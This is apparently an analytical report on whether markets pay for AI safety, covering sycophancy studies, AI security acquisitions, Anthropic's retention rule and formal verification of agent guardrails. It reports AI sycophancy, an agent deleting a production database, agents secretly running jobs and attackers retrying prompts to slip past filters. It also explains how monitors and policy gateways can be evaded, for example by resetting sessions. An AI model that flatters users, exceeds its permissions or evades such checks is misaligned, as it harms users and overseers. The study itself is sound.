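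Nor does being trusted guarantee sales. Among the people in Zou's survey who ranked both assistants, 59% rated Anthropic's Claude as more trustworthy than OpenAI's ChatGPT. Yet Claude was the main assistant for 7% of all respondents and ChatGPT for 58%. Claude's good name also came largely from people who already used it, 76% of whom put it among their three most trusted assistants. Only 41% of those who had merely heard of Claude did so, compared with 54% for ChatGPT and 60% for Google's Gemini among their own non-users. If Anthropic's reputation for safety were bringing in the general public, one would expect the non-users to think better of it than this. (Businesses may well be different.)

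### The taste for flattery

Consumers also like some qualities that make a model less safe. The best studied is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them when it shouldn't.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people in 52 countries talk to four versions of a language model side by side, without knowing which was which. One was generic. The researchers had trained two others on people's judgements of earlier answers, one using everyone's pooled judgements and the other adapted to each participant. The fourth received a written description of the user. Participants then made hypothetical bids of up to $10 for a weekly subscription to each. They offered $0.43 a week more for the individually adapted model than for the generic one, $0.33 more for the pooled one and $0.22 less for the one with the description.

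As a side effect, the extra training made the models more sycophantic, by half a point on a ten-point scale scored by an AI grader, and made them behave more like a friend. People gave higher ratings for both traits, even after the researchers adjusted for the length of the answers. Each point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100, so the half-point increase corresponds to about 1.1 rating points. The trained models also gave more specific answers, and the same calculation for specificity gives about 2.2 rating points. Flattery was therefore part of what people liked about the more valuable models, but specific help seems to have mattered about twice as much.

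Other experiments had similar results. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) had more confidence in a sycophantic model's competence and morals. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users rated an AI with an objective persona 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version.

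There is good evidence on the other side, however. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a chatbot to consult on decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give away. The standard chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the user was inclined to do. A second version, instructed to flatter more, had a gap of 59 points. People found this version less useful and less enjoyable. They were also a little less willing to use it again when that choice had real consequences, though the evidence for this effect is weak.

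These findings are compatible if today's models already flatter people about as much as they like. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest this, and they found no steady rise in sycophancy when they tested 54 other models. This explanation also fits *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, where the ordinary AI scored higher on satisfaction and trust than the objective persona and both deliberately sycophantic ones. If so, a company would gain little by making its chatbot more flattering and might lose customers by making it more candid. Competition would then keep sycophancy roughly where it is, which would avoid a race towards ever more flattery but still leave users with worse advice than a careful adviser would give.

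It is much less clear whether consumers want models that refuse fewer requests, because none of these experiments set out to vary refusals. In theory, consumers have less reason to want refusals than to want less flattery. Someone who acts on flattering advice suffers at least some of the consequences, but when a model refuses to write a fraudulent email, the user is inconvenienced and only other people benefit.

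### Protection for other people

Privacy and accuracy mainly protect the person who is paying. Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, came closer to testing wider concerns. They asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between two AI systems 11 times. Each system offered four of eleven ethical principles, such as privacy, fairness or avoiding harm. The systems had no prices, so the results can't be converted into dollars. But the coefficients imply that about 56% of people would choose a system that offered privacy over an otherwise identical one that offered solidarity, and that about 54% would choose avoiding harm over solidarity.

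Solidarity and sustainability, the principles most obviously about other people, came last. Fairness came second overall, but its rank may partly reflect self-interest, because it mattered most when the AI was assessing the participant's own application for a bank loan. Likewise, avoiding harm mattered most when the participant was the patient.

Averages hide large differences between people. Carroll and colleagues sorted their participants into four groups. The largest (47%) showed almost no preference between principles, apart from a slight one for responsibility. They suggest that this group leaves ethics to regulators, but people who clicked through without reading would produce much the same result. At the other extreme, 8% cared so much about avoiding harm that almost nine in ten of them would choose it over solidarity. A group of that size might support a specialist company, but it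 is too small to set the standard for everyone else's AI.

Support for safer AI looks stronger in opinion polls. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,007 likely US voters want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. However, the poll put no price on the switch, and respondents were asked what they wanted as voters. A law could require every developer to include the switch, whereas buying a safer chatbot leaves all the other systems running, so someone could consistently vote for the switch and refuse to pay $3 a month for it. Consumers' response to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is closer to market behaviour, but they were reacting to a company's conduct rather than trying to buy a safeguard.

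Economists have calculated what avoiding an AI catastrophe is worth, but without asking consumers. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* starts from the value US policymakers place on a life, about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, and spending 5% of national income a year on reducing the risk could be justified. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a hypothetical benevolent planner deciding for all of society would give up 70% or more of yearly consumption to eliminate a 10% risk of immediate extinction.

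No company could charge its customers anything close to this amount, because nearly all of the benefit of one customer's subscription to a safer model would go to other people. How much a customer would pay therefore depends almost entirely on how much she values benefits to strangers.

Experiments can measure that weight. *The Causal Effect of Income Growth on Consumer Social Responsibility* (Bartling, Valero and Weber, 2020) describes a suitable design, in which firms and consumers trade over 30 rounds and products that do less harm to third parties cost more to make. A version for AI could offer buyers two assistants that serve them equally well, where the cheaper one takes more money from a third party. No published study appears to have tried this.

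## What do businesses pay for when they buy AI safety?

Businesses mostly buy AI safety as a kind of computer security. They pay for software that keeps an AI system from leaking their data, misusing their accounts or obeying an intruder. It is much less clear whether they pay extra for a model because its developer is careful. In 2026, several large customers balked at a safeguard that mainly protected other people.

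### What is on sale

The bank with the $500 refund limit could start with a filter, a program that reads the text going into or out of a model and blocks whatever breaks a rule. The filter checks incoming text for prompt injection, meaning instructions planted in ordinary text such as a customer's complaint, and checks outgoing text for card numbers and other confidential data. SecurityWeek describes one such filter, Lakera Guard, whose maker also sells a tool for testing systems before launch. A filter saves the bank money it would otherwise lose to fraud and data leaks.

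Attack testing is meant to find weaknesses in an AI system before criminals do. The startup CalypsoAI tests its customers' systems against more than 10,000 new attack prompts a month and summarizes the results in a risk score, according to F5, the network-security company that bought it. Customers can then fix a fault before it causes a loss, but the score covers only attacks that someone has thought of.

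Monitoring software watches what an agent does as well as what it reads and writes. *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M* (Deutscher, 2026) describes one such product, Zenity's, which finds the agents in a company's network and records which tools and data each can reach. An administrator describes forbidden behaviour in ordinary language, and an AI assistant turns the description into rules. The software checks every action against these rules. If an action breaks one, the software blocks it or shuts down the agent, depending on how serious the breach is. This is close to controllability in the broad sense. For a simple $500 spending limit, though, a gate in the payment software would be more dependable, because no AI has to interpret the rule.

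Access management takes away permissions an agent doesn't need, which reduces the damage it could do. Deutscher gives the example of an agent that can modify a database but only needs to read it. The Replit assistant that deleted a production database could not have done so with read-only access.

Logging helps the bank avoid a second loss, though it does little to prevent the first. Zenity's logs show each step of the agent's reasoning before a breach, along with the application and user session that launched the agent. F5 also advertises audit logs as a way to comply with European privacy and AI law, so the buyer also gets a cheaper audit.

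Many businesses can't use any of these tools properly at first because they don't know which agents they have, so sellers like to start with an inventory. Michael Bargury, a founder of Zenity, told the Israeli newspaper Globes, in *אקזיט סייבר*, about a customer with hundreds of thousands of employees that found it had more than 20 times as many agents as it had thought. A founder has reason to choose a striking example, so the typical customer's estimate is probably closer.

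### Why sellers go through the security department

A large company already has a chief information security officer, with staff, suppliers and an annual budget. A company selling AI security only has to persuade this officer that AI agents are a new route to the data leaks and break-ins the budget already covers, while one selling "AI safety" has to persuade the customer to start paying to prevent a new type of harm. A reader of the BlueDot Impact essay on safety startups advised founders to sell security because companies already fear security failures and fund protection against them.

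The sales pitches follow the same logic. When Palo Alto Networks, one of the largest security companies, agreed to buy the startup Koi, its product chief called AI agents "the ultimate insiders" (Globes, *Palo Alto Networks to buy Israeli co Koi Security for $400m*, 2026). The phrase groups agents with dishonest or careless employees, a risk companies have long paid to protect themselves against.

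Existing suppliers also make AI safety easy to buy. The research firm Forrester told security chiefs in *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* that filters, model scanning and controls on agents would be built into the firewalls and other platforms they already use. A bank that never decided to buy AI safety might therefore get its first agent monitor when it renews a contract.

In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Geoff Ralston, who runs a venture fund for safety startups, models AI safety on cybersecurity, which he describes as a $300 billion industry that made online business possible by making it trustworthy. He expects AI safety companies to do the same. The comparison is reasonable for refund agents. But a security officer's job is to protect the company, so the products they buy have to prevent losses to it. Ralston concedes that purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to deal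 with some of the gravest dangers, including existential threats from misaligned systems.

### What buyers and acquirers have spent

Revenue is the best evidence of demand, and the known revenue is modest. Globes reports that Zenity apparently makes $20–30 million a year. Anthropic made $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which means it took in Zenity's annual revenue about every three or four hours. The whole market is certainly bigger than Zenity, which has competitors, including large security companies that sell similar tools. Still, businesses seem to spend very little on monitoring AI compared with what they spend on using it.

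F5 expects its purchase of Zenity to add about $20 million in revenue in fiscal 2027 and at least one percentage point to revenue growth in each of the following two years, according to RTTNews' *F5 To Acquire Zenity For Around $700 Mln; Raises FY27 Revenue Outlook* (2026). By contrast, F5 said in 2025 that buying CalypsoAI would not materially affect its revenue.

The startups' own prices are far higher than their sales. The table combines Forrester's list with 2026 deals reported by Deutscher, Globes and Palmer (2026) in *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*. Several prices are estimates.

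| Year | Acquirer | Startup | What it adds | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | An AI security suite | $650 million |
| 2025 | Cato Networks | Aim Security | Governance of AI use | $300–350 million |
| 2025 | Check Point | Lakera | Filters for models and agents | About $300 million |
| 2025 | CrowdStrike | Pangea | Detection of attacks on AI | $260 million |
| 2025 | SentinelOne | Prompt Security | Monitoring of employees' AI use | About $250 million |
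| 2025 | F5 | CalypsoAI | Filters and attack testing | $180 million |
| 2025 | Tenable | Apex Security | Risk management for AI systems | About $105 million |
| 2026 | Cyera | Oasis | Agent security | $1 billion |
| 2026 | F5 | Zenity | Agent monitoring | About $700 million |
| 2026 | Palo Alto Networks | Koi | Checks on software and agents on employees' machines | About $400 million |
| 2026 | Upwind | Aegis | Detection of attacks involving agents | About $30 million |

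The seven deals from 2025 total about $2.1 billion, as do the four from 2026. However, an acquisition price is a weaker sign of demand than a sale, because the acquirer is betting on what customers will buy later. F5 is paying between 23 and 35 times Zenity's yearly revenue. Upwind's purchase of Aegis depends even more on future demand, since Aegis had no customers or revenue, according to Globes' *Upwind acquires Israeli AI security startup Aegis*.

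Acquirers may also be reacting to each other. Forrester says they wanted skilled staff and a quick route to market, but above all to avoid being the only big supplier with nothing to say about AI security. A security company could pay a high price for that reason even if few of its customers had asked for the product.

On the other hand, these acquirers talk to security chiefs all the time and are risking their own money. F5 is borrowing up to $500 million to buy Zenity, and it cut its forecast of adjusted earnings per share by 4.1% because of the cost of combining the two companies' products. The deals are fairly small by industry standards. In November 2026 CrowdStrike agreed to pay $43.9 billion for Zscaler, a conventional security company, which is about ten times the total value of the deals in the table.

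AI developers have started buying too. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would acquire Promptfoo, which makes attack-testing tools, and build them into its platform for running agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity M&A Round-Up* (2026) reports Promptfoo's claim that a quarter of the Fortune 500 already used its tools, though a company can use a tool without paying much for it. If developers include such testing in their platforms, the separate market for it may shrink even as more businesses benefit from it.

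### Do safer suppliers charge more?

Businesses also choose between models, and a developer's reputation for safety might affect the price they pay. Some figures from Vercel, a platform through which software developers buy access to many companies' models, seem to support this idea. Yeni Şafak, in *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, reports that open models, which anyone can download, handled more than half of Vercel's text traffic in August 2026, yet Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Anthropic therefore handled less than half of the traffic. If the two figures cover the same period, customers paid Anthropic at least 1.9 times as much per unit of text, on average, as they paid everyone else.

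This is a large premium, but customers are probably paying it for capability. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter covered by its prospectus came from models less than six months old. The older Claude models came from the same safety-minded company, so customers who mainly wanted its reputation had little reason to switch. The newer models may also be safer, but that probably doesn't explain such a quick switch. Anthropic's reputation also didn't protect it from price competition. It cut Opus prices by 20% in September 2026, after OpenAI made a fivefold cut in July.

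Price clearly matters to many buyers. Open models' share of Vercel's traffic roughly quadrupled in four months, from 13% in April. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a cheaper rival from the Chinese company Moonshot, costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. It isn't known how many of the businesses that switched had looked at safety results, or would have changed their minds if they had. The switch shows a strong response to price, but it doesn't show that anybody knowingly chose a dangerous model. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* identifies both costs and trust as metrics that matter to enterprises, but in its example of customers pulling back, some organisations reduced their use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because of the bills.

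Safety features seem more likely to help a supplier win business than to let it raise prices. Security companies often bundle them into larger products, and Forrester advises customers to ask whether they will have to pay separately. Anthropic gives large customers a new monitoring system at no charge. One customer quoted in the announcement says the safeguards let it use AI in parts of its business where it previously could not. A testimonial in a company's own announcement is weak evidence, but the mechanism makes sense, because a developer that earns money on every query can profit from a free safeguard if a bank sends more queries as a result.

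Measuring how much more businesses will pay for safety would require comparing models with the same abilities and different safety records, and no published study appears to have done this with business buyers. Surveys don't measure it either. F5 reports that 88% of organisations have had at least one AI-related operational or security challenge, but F5 sells products to address such challenges, and "challenge" could cover almost any difficulty. The survey of cautious business leaders that Trout and colleagues cite is a little more useful, because slowing the use of AI costs money, but it doesn't show what those leaders would have paid for a guarantee.

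### The Fable data-retention rule

In June 2026 Anthropic unintentionally tested whether businesses would accept a safeguard that inconvenienced them and mostly benefited others. It had just released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model. Many businesses had contracts for zero data retention, under which the developer discards their prompts after analysing them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* ended this arrangement for Fable and the even more restricted Mythos 5. Anyone using either model had to let prompts and answers be stored for 30 days.

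The rule was meant to catch attacks that can't be detected from a single request. In one of Anthropic's examples, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will get through. If each version independently has a 0.5% chance of working, an attacker who sends 500 has a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰). A system can recognize those requests as a single campaign only if it keeps them long enough to compare them. The same goes for espionage and data theft spread over many sessions.

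Anthropic added privacy protections for its customers. By default, its staff could not read stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could read them in limited cases, such as when the automated system flagged one, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. Anthropic normally deleted stored data after 30 days, but The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that it could keep flagged material for up to two years.

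Customers got some of the benefit, because criminals sometimes steal a company's login details and use its account. But much of the benefit was an externality, because the victims of an espionage campaign or a biological weapon would mostly be strangers to the customers who had given up confidentiality.

In a risk report, Anthropic predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule. It also warned of "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow, as quoted by Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*.

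Customers reacted quickly. Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable within a day of the rule taking effect, according to Reuters, citing The Verge. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests for AI, declined to run its verified tests on Fable because doing so would have exposed its secret questions. A large US utility cancelled a trial of whether Fable could run its core power infrastructure when Anthropic refused to promise permanent zero retention, according to a report relayed by the technology site Tom's Hardware in *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*. Nvidia kept Fable away from sensitive work. The data-analysis company Palantir demanded an irrevocable guarantee before it would offer Anthropic's models in its software, according to Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia To Curb AI Use Over Data Safety Fears*. Much of this comes from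 unnamed sources, but the accounts agree with one another and with what Anthropic did next.

Competition made the rule harder to keep. In August OpenAI reaffirmed that approved business customers could use its most capable models with zero data retention. On 1 September Anthropic announced a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with no retention. For nearly three months, Anthropic therefore offered them its best public models without storing the data it had said effective detection requires.

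The replacement keeps the 30-day period but stores prompts and answers in the customer's own cloud account, under encryption keys that the customer holds. Anthropic's software scans this data periodically. If it finds something suspicious, the customer receives the details and decides what to do. Anthropic also receives an alert but can't see the data behind it, the company's safeguards chief told Metz. Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it designed the system with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider systemically important.

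*Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (Help Net Security, 2026) concludes that customers' only objection to review had been who did it. This is probably right for the banks. Many regulated businesses have strict rules about who may see legal advice or unpublished financial information, and they would have had to tell their own customers that another company held the data. Consumers in Zou's survey likewise cared more about human reviewers than about anything else on the list. The kind of business that rejects Anthropic's logs is still willing to pay Zenity to log every step its agents take.

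But changing the reviewer also changes which misuse gets attention. A bank that receives an alert about a stolen key has a strong reason to investigate, because the thief is using its account. It has less reason to investigate an employee who seems to be using the model to attack somebody else, and some reason to keep the matter quiet. Anthropic would care about its model's reputation, but it can no longer read the transcripts to find out what happened.

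The commercial damage from the original rule is hard to measure. Anthropic discusses Fable's data-retention issues in its stock-market prospectus, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists them among the reasons the company's growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter. He also mentions that people disliked three successive Opus models, that OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and that demand may dip in summer. Anthropic's other models kept their old terms, so some customers who avoided Fable may have used Opus instead. The episode does show that customers with alternatives can make a developer redesign a safeguard within three months.

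John Strand, who owns the firm Black Hills Information Security, called the customers' reaction "kind of insane" in Global Security Mag's *Palantir, Nvidia and Booz Allen restrict AI models over data security concerns*, because keeping logs is a basic part of security. He advised companies that still objected to run open models on their own machines, as the defence company Northrop Grumman already does. This keeps their secrets in-house, but no developer is watching for misuse. A strict safeguard on one company's model can therefore push some customers towards models with no outside monitoring.

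Buyers also have trouble checking whether developers keep their promises. The telecoms company C Spire has contracts that stop Anthropic and OpenAI from training on its data, but told The Information that it still can't tell exactly what usage data they collect. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that neither developer has published an independent audit of its new monitoring design. Large companies have lawyers and security teams that consumers lack, but they still face a milder version of Akerlof's problem.

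### Which parts of controllability sell

Businesses buy tools to monitor their AI agents, limit what the agents can access, block individual actions and shut agents down. The evidence is strongest for monitoring and access limits, where at least one specialist company has tens of millions of dollars in sales and acquirers have paid hundreds of millions for others. Businesses want to control these tools themselves and have been much less willing to let an AI developer use similar ones on them, even to catch attackers.

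This demand covers a small part of what worries people about advanced AI. An agent that secretly runs its own jobs on a company's servers raises the company's computing bill, and safety researchers also watch for this behaviour as a warning of worse to come. Monitoring software bought to control the bill could catch it, but the customer has what it paid for once the software blocks the agent. Finding out why the agent tried, and whether a more capable successor would hide it better, is extra work that benefits every user of the model.

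A developer could do that work, fix the fault in training and publish the method so that others could fix it too. Publication would reduce the danger further, but it would also let a cheaper competitor offer the same improvement. A bank that wanted a safer refund agent could then buy from the competitor, and the original developer would have to recover the cost of its research some other way.

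## Can a company prove that its AI is controllable, and sell the proof?

A company can prove that an AI agent will never break certain rules, as long as ordinary software enforces them. A few companies already sell such proofs, or tools that produce them. Nobody appears to have proved anything similar about the judgement of a large language model. A seller who wants to make promises about a model's judgement has to rely on tests, and test results are much easier to invalidate than proofs.

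### Proving the refund limit

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a service close to what the bank with the $500 limit needs. It became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The service runs at a gateway between the agent and its tools. The agent can request a refund of any amount, but the gateway checks each request against the customer's rules and blocks any that no rule permits. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that the check is outside the model because models can hallucinate or follow an attacker's instructions, so nobody should rely on a model to enforce its own limits.

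Customers write the rules in a language called Cedar. A refund limit takes a few lines, the important one being that the amount must be less than 500. To prove that the limit holds, somebody first has to write down what "holds" means. This is the specification:

For every request *r*, if the gateway allows *r*, then the amount of *r* is at most $500.

A program then translates the rules into a logical formula and looks for a counterexample, which would be a request over $500 that the rules allow. Here it's easy to see that there isn't one, because the amount would have to be both below and above $500. The program reaches the same conclusion without trying any particular amount. It can do the same for a large set of interacting rules that nobody could check by eye, because Cedar's designers left out loops and other features that make ordinary programs hard to analyse.

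The analysis is probably most useful when someone edits the rules. AWS gives the example of a retailer that adds a condition to a rule about bulk discounts. The condition narrows an exception, so the agent could now discount an order for 73 units of a limited-edition product, even though the new version looks stricter. The analysis shows that the new rules are more permissive.

The gateway is software too, and might not apply its rules correctly. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes how the developers wrote a mathematical model of Cedar in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved that the model had the properties they wanted. In the process they found and fixed four bugs in the part that checks customers' rules for mistakes. Customers run a separate version of Cedar, written in the programming language Rust. The developers rely on testing rather than proof to check that this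 version matches the model, giving both the same generated inputs and looking for differences.

### What the proof leaves open

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* contains a good example of a faulty specification. Its text limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the rule printed below it only permits amounts under 500, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500. The proof above still holds, because the rule never allows a refund over the limit. To catch the mistake, the bank would need a second specification requiring the gateway to allow every otherwise valid refund of $500 or less, and someone would have to think of writing it.

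That mistake is harmless, but others are not. If the refund tool accepts several currencies and the rule checks only the number, the agent can pay out £450, which is worth more than $500. The forty refunds of $490 would also get through. AWS has since added rules that account for earlier actions and can cap a running total, but AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that these rules count only what happens within one session, and that the software calling the gateway decides when a new session starts. The bank therefore has to make sure that the agent can't reset the count by opening another session.

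These more powerful rules are also harder to write correctly. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a repost of an AWS tutorial, includes a rule meant to stop a banking agent from trading more than $60,000 in a session. As printed, the rule adds up the amounts attached to price look-ups rather than trades. If an agent looked up one price and then traded on it ten times, the total would count only the one look-up. AWS sells the tool and still published this mistake, so its customers will presumably make similar ones.

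Even a perfect limit doesn't ensure that a customer deserved the refund. The bank can formalise part of this question. A duplicate fee appears in the ledger as two identical charges, so the gateway could check for both before letting the agent repay one. But suppose a customer says somebody at the branch promised to waive a fee. The ledger has no record of that conversation, so the agent has to judge whether the customer is telling the truth.

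Nor does the limit show that the agent follows instructions. An agent that rejected every complaint would comply with it perfectly.

### How cheap proof has become

Until recently, writing proofs took so much labor that almost no one could use formal verification. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel (the core of an operating system). *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the work of verifying its 8,700 lines of code at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. In *Prediction* (December 2025), Kleppmann expected AI to change this. He argued that language models are well suited to writing proofs because a small checking program rejects every invalid one, so a hallucination wastes some time but does no other damage.

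The largest demonstration so far came in October 2026, when Anthropic worked with Theorem, a verification startup. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project began with existing fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any crash it. Claude turned each test into a specification that covered every input up to a maximum size, then wrote a proof about the compiled machine code. Rocq, a separate program, checked the proofs. Where a bug made the specification false, Claude could fix the bug and prove the corrected version.

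The proofs cover 239 fuzz-test entry points and all inputs under 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), 900 times the length of the seL4 proof. Their length doesn't matter much, since no person has to read them.

Some of the bugs had escaped ordinary testing for years. *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* (RBC-Ukraine, 2026) mentions one in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory. A fuzz test is very unlikely to hit that combination, but a proof can't be completed until someone has handled it.

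The comparison with seL4 slightly overstates Claude's result. The seL4 team proved that the kernel meets its specification, while Claude proved that the libraries don't crash or misuse memory, so a library could pass and still return the wrong answer every time. The proofs also assume a simplified model of one type of processor and of the Linux operating system, and cover only programs that do one thing at a time. A closer comparison is the verification of the messaging app Signal's protocol. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia (2026), a tool built by the researcher Chuyue Sun and colleagues did this in half a day for under $500, when a similar job had previously taken three specialists five months.

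As proofs become easier to produce, more of the work lies in deciding what to prove. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports an experiment in which Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos 5 software containing 21 known logic bugs, meaning places where a program breaks a rule it is supposed to follow. In one version of the experiment, the model looked for bugs by trying to write an informal proof that the code was correct. It found eight bugs when it had to work out the rules for itself, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule that the code broke. The difference is large, though it probably overstates how much a customer would gain by writing a good specification, because the model could also use the supplied rule to work out where to look.

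*An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, by the cryptography company Succinct, also reports that it was harder to write the definitions people must take on trust than to get the proofs. The exercise was still worthwhile because it exposed an error in 30 pages of dense mathematics. AI can write specifications too, but June Andronick and Gerwin Klein of the verification company Proofcraft warned in Inc. Russia that this can give developers a false sense of security.

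Software that has been proved correct can also have bugs in parts the proof doesn't cover. Ten AI agents wrote a version of the compression library zlib in Lean and proved it correct, as *Who Watches the Watchers* recounts. A tester then ran the program 105 million times. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports that the tester found no memory errors in the Lean-generated code, but did find two bugs outside the proofs' coverage. One was in the runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program depends on. This is a very good result for formal verification, but it isn't quite what a customer would understand by "proved correct".

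### Who pays for proofs

AWS doesn't sell its proofs separately. It charges for each request the gateway checks and includes the analysis of the rules in the service. As with other safety features that suppliers bundle into larger products, the proof alone has no market price.

The companies most willing to pay for proof by itself may be those that run smart contracts, which are programs that hold money on a blockchain and pay it out automatically. A mistake in such a program can lose the money within minutes, and anyone can look for one. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*, describes how one startup in this business began. In 2021, Charles Cooper, who leads work on the programming language Vyper, introduced a bug that let attackers take more than $60 million from the exchange Curve and other projects in 2023. Ramana Kumar, a former safety researcher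 at Google DeepMind, offered to help prove that the corrected software was sound, and the two founded Sequent.

Curve is now Sequent's first paying customer. For one type of pool, where depositors leave money for others to trade against, Sequent has proved that no user can take more than a set amount from the depositors, whatever they do and in any order. The guarantee closely resembles a refund limit. It is easier to state than most guarantees people want from an AI agent, because everything that matters happens inside the program.

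Theorem sells proof to a different kind of buyer. VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI-written bugs before they ship* describes a customer with a 1,500-page technical standard and an old, slow program that kept crashing. Theorem condensed the standard into a specification of a few hundred lines, had AI write 16,000 lines of new code, and checked that the code matched the specification. The new program ran a hundred times as fast, and the customer put it into use without anyone on its staff reading the code. So the customer was buying speed, and the checking made it reasonable to accept unreviewed code, which might be an example of a negative alignment tax.

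Investors expect many more customers to follow. Sequent has raised $2.2 million and Theorem $6 million. *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification* (Kim, 2026) reports a much larger first round for &Truth, a public benefit corporation founded in early 2026. Harmonic, whose verification agent chipmakers including Nvidia are testing, has raised $295 million. As with the security startups, these sums show what investors expect, not what customers have spent. At least one experienced buyer, Antithesis, was disappointed, though it sells a competing approach, testing. Will Wilson, who runs the company, told Inc. Russia that it had spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and that its own tests then found more faults in the verified code.

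Proofs about shared software are harder to sell than proofs about one company's system. Everyone who uses one of the 123 open-source libraries benefits from Claude's proofs, so each user has a reason to wait for somebody else to pay. Anthropic and Theorem produced those proofs without charging the users. Curve's pools and the bank's refund rules each belong to one company, which gets most of the benefit of a proof and can be charged for it.

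### Extending proof to the AI itself

The proofs sold so far concern ordinary software, including software written by AI or placed around it. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious guarantee that would use a world model, a specification and a verifier to bound the harm an AI system could do in the world. They argued that above some level of risk, developers should have to provide such a guarantee, as the builders of other safety-critical systems do. The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-author, went further in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. He called for a ban on releasing artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them.

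Tegmark also described one way to work around the fact that nobody can read a neural network. His group trained a network to add numbers, used an automated method to extract what it had learned as a short Python program, and then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including ones that weren't in the network's training data. He called this a toy example. The proof was possible because addition, unlike "a deserved refund", has an exact definition.

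Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, criticized the world model. A proof is about symbols, and physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules for deriving the effects of an AI system's actions. Even with complete rules, a verifier would need accurate data about the starting conditions, which nobody could collect for most situations that matter. Dickson was puzzled that leading researchers had mostly dismissed limits that engineers had understood for decades.

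This objection barely applies to the refund limit, because a ledger is already made of symbols and the bank wrote the rules, but it applies fully to biological weapons. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic said that one proposal of this sort amounted to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists still don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does, so they can't supply a model that predicts which molecules are dangerous. Proof therefore works best against losses that customers already pay to avoid, and is hardest to provide for the catastrophes that a market is least likely to pay to prevent.

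Supporters of the proposal reply that a useful guarantee doesn't require a complete model of the world. For example, a laboratory could prove, without modelling any biology, that its DNA synthesiser will only make sequences from an approved list. This seems right, but somebody still has to decide which sequences are safe enough for the list, and researchers who need a new sequence will want a machine without the restriction.

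The other reply is that formal methods were rare because people had to write the proofs, and AI is removing that obstacle just as attackers become more dangerous. The claim about proofs has held up since 2024. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how a team of AI agents produced a computer-checked proof of that theorem in just under two weeks. But Dickson's objection was mostly about models and measurements, and the bank can't use a better theorem prover to find out whether an employee really promised to waive the fee.

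The model used in a proof can be wrong even when it describes code that the company wrote itself. Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, is trying to verify its own code. Its paper *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how this work caught problems in the design of one feature, and how verification can miss a problem when the finished code differs from the model that the company proved correct. If a model of a program can be wrong in this way, it is hard to be confident about a model of people's behaviour.

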